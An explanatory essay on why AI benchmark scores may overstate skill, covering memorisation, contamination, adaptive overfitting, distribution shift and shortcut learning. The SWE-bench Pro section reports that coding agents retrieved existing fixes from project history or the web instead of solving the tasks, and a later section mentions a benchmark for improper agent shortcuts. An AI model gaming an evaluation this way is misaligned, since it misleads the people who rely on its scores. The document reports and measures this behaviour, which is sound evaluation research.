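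The blogger is right that, in general, a sufficiently poor detector would leave a memorised lead almost untouched. Here, the 13.1-point lead is about 65 tasks. After filtering at 0.7, the lead is 9.6 points, or about 41 to 44 of the remaining 425 to 460 tasks. If the entire lead came from memorisation, the auditor would have missed at least three in five of the memorised successes, even though Anthropic chose that setting to catch as many as possible.

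That rate is high for copied patches but believable for partial memories. If a model has memorised only that Django gained an option called `edit_only`, it can write the rest of the patch differently. The finished patch shares one name with the original, and every passing patch must contain it. An auditor that reads only the patch can't tell whether the name came from memory or a guess. The filter also might not catch the effects of training on close variants of test tasks.

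Anthropic's own description also contains evidence of some memorisation. In one task, Mythos Preview worked out and tested a solution, then ended with the exact helper functions of the original repair. When Anthropic relaxed the filter to readmit suspicious tasks, the older models' pass rates fell while Mythos Preview's stayed roughly level. Anthropic says this is consistent with the model having memorised some of the harder tasks. Some later Claude models also often recall published code. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole programs from specifications, measures the share of 12-token code sequences in an agent's program that also occur in the published original. That share exceeded half on 24 to 30 tasks for Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, while eight other models never reached that level.

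The filter was designed to explain the lead over Opus 4.6, and it leaves the 51 passes on flawed tasks largely unexplained. On SWE-bench Verified, 8% to 15% of the tasks is 40 to 75 tasks. If the filter removed 75 and all were flawed, only seven flawed tasks would be left, and Mythos Preview could have kept its pass rate of about 94% without solving any of them. If it removed 40, the model must have passed at least 14 flawed tasks that the filter did not remove. Given the published range, memorisation could account for most or all of the 51 passes, or for few of them.

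Mythos Preview was probably a much better programmer than Opus 4.6, since its lead remained after filtering and Anthropic reports similar gains on private coding tests. But the part of its score above 83.6% is weak evidence of skill. A model that correctly fixes every reported bug but chooses its own function names could score ten points lower.

### Disguising the code

Chen and colleagues also tested for memorisation without a detector, by disguising the projects in SWE-bench Verified while keeping the bugs and the behaviour of the code the same. Their software rewrote the bug report, renamed files and functions, reordered definitions and rewrote some code near the repair. One Django class, `QuerySet`, became `LedgerSuite`. The software translated the agent's commands back into the original names, so the usual tests could still grade the patch.

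Scores fell for all four models. DeepSeek-v4-Flash dropped from 72.8% to 66.8%, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite from 56.7% to 42.3%, although the team tested Gemini only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage. Changing the names caused most of the drop, and rewording the bug report had little effect. The agents also had to search much more. In one Django task, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same patch.

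The disguise might simply have made the tasks harder, so the team repeated the test on 110 tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. That model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This supports the idea that familiarity had raised the earlier scores, but the sample is small. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise cut the model's score from 46.8% to 35.6%. The same proportional drop here would have meant only four or five fewer solved tasks, a difference that chance could hide.

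Familiarity with a project includes more than leaked answers. A programmer who knows Django well finds the right file faster, which helps with any work on Django but not with a company's private code. The drop of 6 to 14 points therefore measures how much the models relied on both project knowledge and memorised repairs. These models were smaller or older than Mythos Preview, so the size of the drop can't be applied to its score.

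### SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer test with longer tasks, but it withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and AI agents supervised by a researcher investigated these and found 200 broken. In a separate review of the same 286 tasks, with five engineers per task, the engineers found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall.

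Meanwhile, the best models had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, again passing the apparent ceiling of about 70%. Some of the excess here is due to faulty tests that were too lenient and accepted incomplete repairs. The agents named this as the problem in 4.1% of all tasks, and it was the label the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of tasks. To score 80.3%, a model that passed every sound task and every lenient one would still have to pass 26 of the other broken tasks by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers'.

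Agents may have found some of those answers while taking the test. The code given to a model can include its project's history, and the later repair may be stored there or on the public web. Jain, of the code editor company Cursor, used an AI agent to check how models reached their answers (*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*). In 63% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 Max solved, the model had retrieved the repair instead of working it out. Its scores fell sharply when the testers sealed the project history and restricted internet access. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), a blog post for users of a coding tool, reports a drop of 21.48 points for the Chinese model GLM-5.2 under similar safeguards. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had already removed the benchmark from its rankings for this reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds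 roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Looking up an answer is different from remembering it, and can be sensible in ordinary work, where a programmer would use an existing fix. But a new bug has no fix to look up, so these successes would not carry over to it. Testers can prevent lookup by removing the history and blocking the relevant websites, whereas preventing memorisation would require retraining the model.

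Lenient grading affects the older benchmark too. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the results of SWE-bench Verified's tests with decisions by project maintainers, the people who choose which changes to accept. They would have rejected many of the AI patches that passed. METR, which evaluates AI systems, cautions that the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would. The same benchmark can therefore reject good patches and accept unusable ones, and the two kinds of error need not cancel out. (Grading errors also affect τ-bench, the customer-service test.)

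### How much leakage changes a score

Having test items in its training data does not always raise a model's score. Anthropic found that most of the question-and-answer pairs in CharXiv Reasoning, a test about scientific charts, were in Mythos Preview's training data. It rewrote 100 items so that the correct answers changed, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview and two competitors all scored higher on the rewritten items than on the originals. The new versions may have been slightly easier, but a model that relied on memorised answers should have done worse on them.

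BrowseComp asks for facts that are hard to find online. To measure recall, Anthropic tested Mythos Preview without search tools or time to reason, and it still answered 24.0% of the questions correctly. Some of those replies contained long deductions, so Anthropic also counted only the short replies. This reduced the figure to 15.1%, which Anthropic considers a better upper limit on memorisation. The model normally scored 86.9%, so memorised answers could not account for most of its score, but they could account for more than the last few points that separate leading models.

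Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured how leaked test problems affect accuracy. They trained small language models from scratch on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with written solutions. With ten copies or fewer, the models did barely better than with none. At around 100 copies, accuracy jumped. The gain came entirely from memorisation, since accuracy fell back to almost zero when the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

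Even one copy of the test set in the training data measurably lowered the models' loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Loss normally falls towards a floor as developers use more computing power. With that single copy, almost every model's loss on the solutions was below the floor estimated for clean data. The models had stored something about the solutions long before they could reproduce them.

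Recall was also fragile. When the team made the models choose words more randomly, accuracy fell by a factor of up to 40 in heavily contaminated models, but only by about half in those that had seen ten copies or fewer. Long solutions were harder to reproduce than short ones, and extra training on fresh text reduced the effect of the leak.

The threshold of 100 copies does not apply directly to commercial models. The largest model in the study had 344 million parameters and trained on about 6.9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which 100 copies of MATH made up about 2%. The same copies would be a far smaller share of a leading model's training data, which should weaken their effect. However, larger models in the study gained more from the same number of copies.

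The small models also had almost no ability to solve the problems on their own, so they had to recall whole solutions. A strong programming model can write nearly all of the pylint repair and lacks only the name `get_annotation`. A memory too faint to reproduce the patch might still supply that name.

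## Do scores become inflated when developers keep tuning to the same test?

Repeated tuning can inflate a score even if no test answers have leaked into the training data. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for improper shortcuts by AI agents in machine-learning tasks, distinguishes leaks through the data from leaks through the evaluator, which occur when developers repeatedly query the same held-out set. Each score reveals a little about the hidden cases, and developers who base their choices on that information overfit to the test set, which is called adaptive overfitting.

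### How scores leak information

The earlier example had 200 versions of a support agent's instructions and a test of 115 tasks. Suppose every version has a true reliability of 95% and the versions fail independently of each other. The chance that a given version passes all 115 tasks is 0.95^115, or 0.27%. With 200 versions, there is a 42% chance that at least one gets a perfect score and a 98% chance that at least one misses no more than one task. On average, the best version scores 99.5%, but it is no better than the other 199 and will average 95% on new tasks.

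The effect shrinks quickly on larger tests. With 10,000 tasks, the best of the 200 versions would score about 95.6%. The effect also shrinks if the versions tend to fail on the same tasks, because their scores then differ less by luck.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives a limit on how far chance can distort scores when developers choose all their systems before seeing any test results. If k systems take a test of n independent cases, the probability that at least one score differs from that system's true reliability by more than ε is at most 2k × exp(−2ε²n). On a 10,000-case test, 200 systems will all score within 2.1 percentage points of their true reliability with 95% confidence. With a hundred times as many systems, the margin grows only to 2.6 points.

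The limit no longer holds when developers use earlier scores to build later systems. Suppose a contestant submits 1,000 sets of coin flips to a contest with 1,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers are secret. The best set will get about 55% right by luck. But the contestant can do better by keeping the 500 or so sets that scored above 50% and answering each question the way most of those sets do. These sets match the secret answers about 51.3% of the time on average, and the majority vote combines their small advantages into a score of about 71%. On new questions, the same method of guessing would score about 50%, since the contestant knows nothing about the subject.

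Blum and Hardt observe that the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, far faster than the logarithmic growth when systems are fixed in advance. This is a worst case, in which someone deliberately exploits the scores. An honest developer who keeps whichever change raises the score uses the same information, but less efficiently.

### Leaderboards that reveal less

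Dwork and colleagues (2015) proposed a "reusable holdout", a filter between developers and the held-out data. The filter compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, it reports only the training score, which the developers already know. If they differ by more than a set amount, it reports the held-out score with random noise added. Developers therefore learn very little about the held-out cases from most queries.

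Blum and Hardt designed a simpler rule for competitions, called the Ladder. If a submission beats the contestant's previous best score by a fixed step, the Ladder shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the old score. In the coin-flip contest, a step of three percentage points would give the contestant only a handful of new scores from 1,000 submissions. The contestant could not build the majority vote without knowing which of the other submissions were slightly better than chance.

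The proof counts the possible histories of a contest. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the step is η, a contestant's score can improve at most about 1/η times. Every other submission returns a number the contestant has already seen. A short list of the improvements therefore records everything the contestant has learned, which limits how many different systems they could have built in response. Blum and Hardt then apply the bound for fixed systems to all of these possible systems. With a suitable step, the error in the best score grows no faster than the cube root of log(kn)/n, however contestants choose their submissions.

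When the two researchers attacked both kinds of leaderboard, the ordinary one quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder developed only a small bias. However, *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder has a vulnerability that causes severe overfitting when the sample is small. Neither method helps much with a public benchmark that developers can download and run themselves, because nobody can limit the scores they see.

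### The rebuilt image tests

By 2019 researchers had been tuning image classifiers to the same two tests for almost ten years. CIFAR-10 tests whether a model can sort tiny pictures into ten classes, and ImageNet uses larger photographs and many more classes. If repeated tuning inflates scores, the effect should have appeared in scores on these tests.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They drew new images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions, producing 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They then ran models from a decade of research on the old and new tests. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test.

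Those drops look like the overfitting that many people had expected. To find out whether they were, Recht and colleagues split the difference between a model's old and new error rates into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

L_S is the error rate on the old test, and L_D is the error rate the model would have on an unlimited supply of images like those in the old test. L_S′ and L_D′ are the same quantities for the new test. The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, due to tuning on the old images. The middle bracket is the distribution gap, which arises if the new images are harder in general. The last is the sampling gap, due to chance in which new images the team drew.

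The gap due to luck is too small to explain the drop in scores. With 10,000 images, the 95% margin of error is at most one point either way, while the ImageNet scores fell by at least 11 points. To separate the other two gaps, the team compared older models with newer ones. Newer models come after more rounds of tuning to the old test, so if tuning had inflated the scores, the newer models' lead should have shrunk on the new images, but it grew. Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

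A few of the CIFAR-10 results show how this worked near the top of the scale:

| Model | Old test | New test | Points lost | Failures multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model (AutoAugment PyramidNet) | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 2.5 |
| VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 2.2 |
| Random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 1.9 |

The best model lost the fewest points, but its failure rate rose by the largest factor, from 1.6% to 4.5%. Harder images are enough to explain that increase without overfitting. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model in which every image has a difficulty, every classifier has a skill, and the chance of success depends on the gap between them. If every image becomes harder by the same amount, their model reproduces all four new scores in the table to within half a point. From VGG to the best model, failures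 fell by a factor of 4.4 on the old test and 3.4 on the new one, so most of the improvement was real.

The team also showed how easily image selection can change scores. They paid workers to say whether each candidate photograph showed a given object, then used the answers to assemble three ImageNet tests. On average, 73% of workers had selected each image in the first test, 85% in the second and 93% in the third. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the first, 3.2 points lower on the second and 2.1 points higher on the third, although all three contained correctly labelled images. Small differences in selection can therefore cause drops of the observed size, but this doesn't show exactly what caused this one. Workers had selected the original images 71% of the time, almost the same rate as for the test with the largest drop.

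The comparison could miss adaptive overfitting if tuning inflated every model's score by about the same number of points, because the newer models would keep their lead. Recht and colleagues say that ruling this out would require a test set drawn at the same time as the original and kept hidden ever since.

They suggest two reasons why a decade of tuning did so little harm. Researchers may work like the Ladder algorithm, because they adopt a new method only when it clearly beats the old one. The models may also have been so similar that picking the top scorer rewarded little luck, since researchers trained them by similar methods on a fixed set of images. The networks did make many of the same errors on CIFAR-10.

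### Evidence from competitions

Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, keeps the kind of hidden test that Recht and colleagues lacked. According to *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), contestants see their scores on a public leaderboard during the contest, while a private leaderboard based on other data stays hidden until the end. If contestants overfit to the public data, their private scores should be lower than their public ones.

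Repeatedly tuning to the same test can inflate scores. In a contest to pick out signals of the Higgs boson, which drew almost 2,000 participants, one team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth on the private one. The team had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020). *MLE-bench* (2024) tests AI agents on old Kaggle contests and grades them against the private leaderboards because some human entries had overfitted the public ones.

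Such cases do not seem typical. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared public and final results across many Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt had also found little overfitting in the real contest they tested the Ladder on, where the public scores were mostly within the error expected from chance.

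A system can also fall in rank by chance. MS MARCO is a test of search engines. The leader on its 5,793 public queries had an expected rank of third or fourth on a private set, depending on the scoring rule, when graders used the same kind of labels (*MS MARCO* (2021)). But the private set had only 45 queries, too few to separate several good systems reliably.

### New arithmetic problems for language models

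One of the protections that Recht and colleagues described is weaker for language models. The image researchers they studied all used a fixed training set, whereas a language model's developer chooses the training data and can include material that resembles the test. In the extreme case, the developer can train on the test itself, as Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) deliberately did with tiny models in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*. One model with 69 million parameters scored 98.0% on the school-maths test GSM8K, above the leaderboard's best of 95.6%, but 0% on the only test in the collection that they had left out of its training.

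Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) looked for milder inflation in ordinary models. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, they commissioned GSM1k, a new test designed to resemble GSM8K. People wrote the problems without help from a language model. A second person solved each problem, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. The team chose the final 1,205 problems to match those in GSM8K in number of steps and size of answer.

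The new problems matched the old GSM8K problems well. When annotators saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones. Two language models that predate GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

Many small open models did worse on the new problems. Yi-6B-Chat fell from 43.7% to 35.7%, the largest drop, and Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 75.2% to 69.0%. Scores for the leading models of mid-2024 barely changed. GPT-4o scored 93.1% on the old problems and 92.9% on the new ones, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus scored slightly higher on the new ones. One version of Gemini 1.5 Pro lost only half a point with the standard prompt but 3.5 points with a different one.

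These results are evidence against large inflation in the leading models, but they are weaker evidence about the last few points. With tests of this size, the margin of error on GPT-4o's 0.2-point drop is about two points either way, and the model was failing only about 7% of problems. The new problems may also be slightly easier, which could hide a small drop.

Leaked questions explain only part of the drops in the weaker models. Zhang and colleagues measured how likely each model was to generate the text of GSM8K, a rough sign that the test was in its training data, and found a correlation of 0.36 with the size of the drop. Math-Shepherd, a maths model built on Mistral 7B, lost 7.2 points although it was not especially likely to generate the test text, while some models that were very likely to generate it lost almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers may have collected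 training data similar to the benchmark, or chosen the final version of a model by its benchmark score, which is adaptive overfitting in the strict sense.

Mistral's largest model showed no drop, even though other Mistral models did. Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone, so Zhang and colleagues think a sufficiently strong model learns to solve such problems even if it has seen the test. Claude Mythos Preview's results on Anthropic's rewritten chart questions fit this explanation.

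### Training on the test task

Developers can also prepare a model for a type of test without using the test's actual questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task" and do not consider it cheating. Examples include adding question-and-answer exercises to a model's early training and choosing the mixture of training data by its effect on benchmark scores.

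One study compared 56 open base models, which have not yet been trained to act as chat assistants, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. For the same amount of training compute, models released after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a maths test. The researchers then trained every model further on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K. Afterwards, the newer models led by only about half a point on each test, a difference that was not statistically significant.

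Much of the newer models' lead on MMLU came from skill with the multiple-choice format. Their lead fell from about 7 points to 0.8 when the team scored models by the probability they assigned to each answer, without listing the options. On ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no clear lead until the team rewrote the questions as multiple choice, which put them ahead by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Memorised MMLU answers could not have produced this pattern across the three tests.

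Learning a format is a real skill that carries over to other tests in the same format, but it is misleading to read the resulting gain in MMLU score as greater knowledge. The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because 600,000 maths examples may teach mathematics as well as the style of the test. If older models catch up after the same training, the newer models' advantage was easy to acquire, but it may still have been real. The study also found similar effects in 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, but did not test the leading commercial systems.

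### Close variants in the training data

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of semantic duplicates, which are training items that look different from a test question but have the same underlying solution. For example, a test may ask for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data may contain a program that does this with different names and structure.

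The team searched the published training data of Olmo 3, an open model, covering all the data from its later training stages and a 1% sample of the earlier text. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems they checked from CodeForces, a programming contest site. Standard filters look mainly for matching text, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

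To measure the effect, they split each of three benchmarks in half and trained Olmo 3 on rewritten variants of one half. They then tested it on the original questions from both halves and on a related benchmark. The table gives one representative kind of rewriting for each:

| Benchmark | Before training | Half with variants in training | Other half | Related benchmark, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
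| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 66.0% | 85.8% | 86.2% | 28.3%, 29.3% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1%, 49.3% |
| MBPP (Python exercises) | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |

The model gained about 20 points on both halves of MuSR but almost nothing on TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, because the gain extends to unseen questions from the same benchmark but not to similar tasks elsewhere. However, Olmo 3 was close to guessing on TrueDetective, so that test may have been too hard to show an improvement. Training on texts that were merely similar to MuSR questions had little effect. With MBPP, by contrast, the model gained even more on HumanEval, a related programming test, than on MBPP itself. The variants barely helped with ZebraLogic, but that result is hard to interpret because copies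 of about half the test were already in Olmo 3's training data by mistake.

The team then tested a level of duplication closer to what they had found in real training data, with four variants of each selected MuSR question among 10,000 training examples. After ten passes through the data, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than the same models trained without the variants. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the model trained without variants got worse. The experiment used variants of 125 questions at once, which made up 5% of the data, whereas the team had found no natural duplicates of MuSR questions in the material they searched. The result shows that such exposure can raise the scores of small open models, but not how much it has raised those of leading models, whose training data are secret.

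Scores on the unseen half of MuSR rose as much as scores on the half whose variants were in training, so a new test that closely matched the benchmark would probably not have revealed the shallow generalisation. GSM1k is a test of this kind, so the leading models' steady scores on it are only weak evidence that their skill extends to other kinds of arithmetic problem.

Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that developers might cover all the common tasks in training, and that a system could then be useful even if it generalised poorly beyond them. A support agent trained this way could handle routine requests extremely reliably. But in the earlier example, the 5% of real requests that were unusual caused 20 of the agent's 21 failures per thousand, and developers are least likely to have covered those requests.

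## Do gains near the top of a test carry over to different inputs?

Researchers studying distribution shift have found that, across large groups of models, those that do better on the original test usually also do better on changed inputs, often by a predictable amount. But models with the same test score can behave very differently once the inputs change. Most of the detailed evidence comes from image classifiers, which researchers can train by the thousand.

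### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended the work on rebuilt image tests to many other kinds of change. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to modern neural networks, and scored each one on held-out data like its training data and on shifted data, such as satellite photographs from later years or wildlife pictures from cameras in new places. The two scores fell close to a straight line when plotted against each other. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models on one rebuilt version of CIFAR-10, and 98.4% among 162 models on the satellite photographs. The fit was looser for the wildlife pictures, at 54% for models trained from scratch.

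Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data usually moved it along the line but not off it. If a change like these takes a model from 95% to 99%, it should help on shifted data too.

The line is much straighter when both axes use the probit scale. The probit of a percentage is the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, that has that percentage of the area to its left. The probits of 50%, 84% and 97.7% are 0, 1 and 2. The scale stretches the region near 100%, so going from 98% to 99% is a step of 0.27, while going from 50% to 51% is a step of 0.025.

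Suppose that customer-support agents follow a line with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1, so that each agent's probit is one lower on changed requests than on its test:

| Score on the test | Probit | Probit on changed requests | Score on changed requests | Failures per 1,000, test and changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.64 | 0.64 | 74% | 50 and 260 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 1.33 | 91% | 10 and 92 |
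| 99.9% | 3.09 | 2.09 | 98% | 1 and 18 |

On this line, the last points carry over to changed requests, although failures fall 14-fold there and 50-fold on the test. A competent agent can therefore improve by different factors on the two. The difference is small when the changed cases are only slightly harder. The agent in the earlier example went from 95% to 99.5% on its test, a 10-fold drop in failures, and its old version failed on 80 changed cases per thousand. A line with a slope of 1 predicts about 10 failures per thousand for the new version, close to the 8 that a 10-fold drop would give.

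A narrowly tuned agent could depart from the linear trend between test scores and scores on changed requests. It might reach 99.9% on the test while staying near 74% on changed requests, because its developers had fixed only the kinds of failure that the test contains.

There is less evidence for the linear relationship between original and new test scores near the top of the scale. The best CIFAR-10 model in Recht and colleagues' comparison scored 98.4%, and ImageNet scores were lower, so applying the relationship at 99.9% is probably an extrapolation. The models were also trained in fairly ordinary ways, so the experiments did not cover cases such as a vendor generating thousands of practice conversations in the style of one benchmark.

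Miller and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to explain why a line might appear. Two classes of input form clouds centred on μ and −μ, with the same spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ separates them with a flat boundary. The probit of its accuracy is θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖), which is the distance from a cloud's centre to the boundary in units of spread. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and moves their centres in a random direction.

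In a space with very many dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to run nearly parallel to the boundary, so the push hardly affects accuracy. Every classifier's new probit is therefore close to α/γ times its old one. The argument requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifier. If an adversary who knows the classifiers picks the direction, the relationship can fail to hold. For a support agent, a new range of products is like the random push, while a fraudster who probes the agent for weak spots is closer to the adversary.

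### Measuring a departure from the line

A system that does well on shifted data may simply be better at everything. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate this general improvement from any special ability to cope with change. They fit a baseline β to ordinary models, so that β(x) is the expected accuracy on shifted data for a model that scores x on the original test. The effective robustness of a model f is then

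ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is its accuracy on the original test and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted data. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero. The narrowly tuned agent scores 74% on changed requests when the line predicts 98%, so its effective robustness is −24 points.

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. Researchers had designed 86 of the models to be robust, for example by training them on artificially altered pictures. Most of these methods gave no effective robustness on new, unaltered photographs. Success with artificial changes, such as blur and added noise, at best weakly predicted success with natural ones.

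Training on larger and more varied image collections was the main exception, but the benefit was small and inconsistent. One network trained on 11,000 image classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, while another trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

Effective robustness can also be positive for models that have become less accurate. Models trained to resist deliberately distorted pictures averaged 6.7 points above the line on a test that counts the worst result from several neighbouring video frames. But for a common network design, this training lowered accuracy on that test by an average of 8.5 points compared with the ordinary version. The models had lost so much accuracy on the easier frames that the line predicted even worse results on the test. A buyer therefore needs to know the accuracy on changed inputs as well as the distance from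 the line. Estimating that distance also requires results from many comparable systems, which a buyer of support agents may not have.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

The second finding comes from experiments that compare models with nearly equal test scores. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score about equally well on held-out data but have learned different things. Developers can't use the test to choose between these models, so which one they get depends on chance.

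D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the model's starting values and other chance elements of training. The copies averaged 75.9% on the ordinary ImageNet test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test did not clearly predict its score on the altered pictures. The problem persisted in 30 copies of a stronger model first trained on 300 million images, whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.1 points on the ordinary test and 1.9 points on low-contrast pictures.

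Ten versions of a system that detects signs of diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs performed similarly on images from familiar cameras but varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training. The new-camera set had only 287 images, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample alone did not explain the extra variation. Two of the versions also had very similar relationships between predicted risk and actual disease on the familiar cameras but clearly different ones on the new camera, a difference that a hospital could not have detected from the standard test.

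Language models with similar scores on a test can differ much more on other inputs. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) trained 100 copies of the early language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test. The paper also tested them on sentence pairs that swap subject and object, where a model has to recognise that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

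These results can coexist with a nearly perfect line. On a plot that runs from weak models to strong ones, small deviations from the line look negligible, but they can outweigh the difference between two models a point apart. For the last points, the size of the scatter relative to the gain is what matters. For the pixelated pictures, the standard deviation of 2.4 points is about 0.09 on the probit scale, while a rise from 99% to 99.5% is 0.25. If the scatter near the top were that small and the slope were close to 1, the better-scoring system would usually also be better on changed inputs.

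The scatter is sometimes far larger. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of datasets with shifts from real applications. In one of them, Camelyon17, models must detect whether a small image of tissue contains a tumour, and the shifted images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on the original test scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital. On the probit scale that range is 1.64, which is more than the distance from 95% to 99.9%. With scatter this large, a system that scores 99.9% on its original test could do worse at a new hospital than one that scores 95%.

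### Shortcuts

Models with equal scores can differ because a test often allows several ways to reach the right answer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. One example is a system that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals, the system could make fairly good predictions from the hospital alone.

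Held-out scans from the same hospitals do not reveal such a shortcut, because the rule the system learned works on them too. This differs from memorisation, since the system has never seen those scans.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two situations that affect the last points differently. In the first, the shortcut and the proper signs of disease give equally good scores, so a model with the highest possible score might use either. In the second, the shortcut contains extra information. They cite a skin cancer diagnosis system that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they already considered cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph did not show, in which case a model would have to use the ink to get the best possible score. A model that ignored the ink would score worse on the test but be more useful to a doctor examining an unmarked patient.

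### When higher scores go with worse results elsewhere

If the last gains come from a shortcut that fails under shift, accuracy on the shifted inputs should fall as accuracy on the original test nears the top. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this pattern on the tumour images. They repeatedly retrained the final layer of each of ten networks, varying the random seed and the length of training. Among versions of the same network, those with slightly higher accuracy on the original test tended to be less accurate at the new hospital.

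Teney and colleagues also used a method that pushes models to rely on different features, which gave a wider spread of scores. Accuracy at the new hospital at first rose with the test score, then fell as the test score kept rising. They take this as a sign that accuracy on shifted data peaks, and that beyond the peak a model fits the original conditions too closely. In four of five other datasets, accuracy on shifted data also fell to some extent as the test score rose. On two of them, choosing the stage of training with the best test score meant accepting lower accuracy on the shifted data.

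Earlier studies could have missed the pattern because of the models they chose. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes through the data and put all the networks on one plot, the downward slopes disappeared. The plot instead showed a vertical band of models with similar test scores but very different results at the new hospital.

A strong average correlation can also hide inputs on which better models do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to decide whether a chest X-ray shows anything abnormal, then tested them on 71,433 images from a different hospital system. The models' accuracy on the original data and their accuracy on the new images had a correlation of 0.86. But on a subset of 55,000 of the new images (77%), the correlation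 was −0.60. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs.

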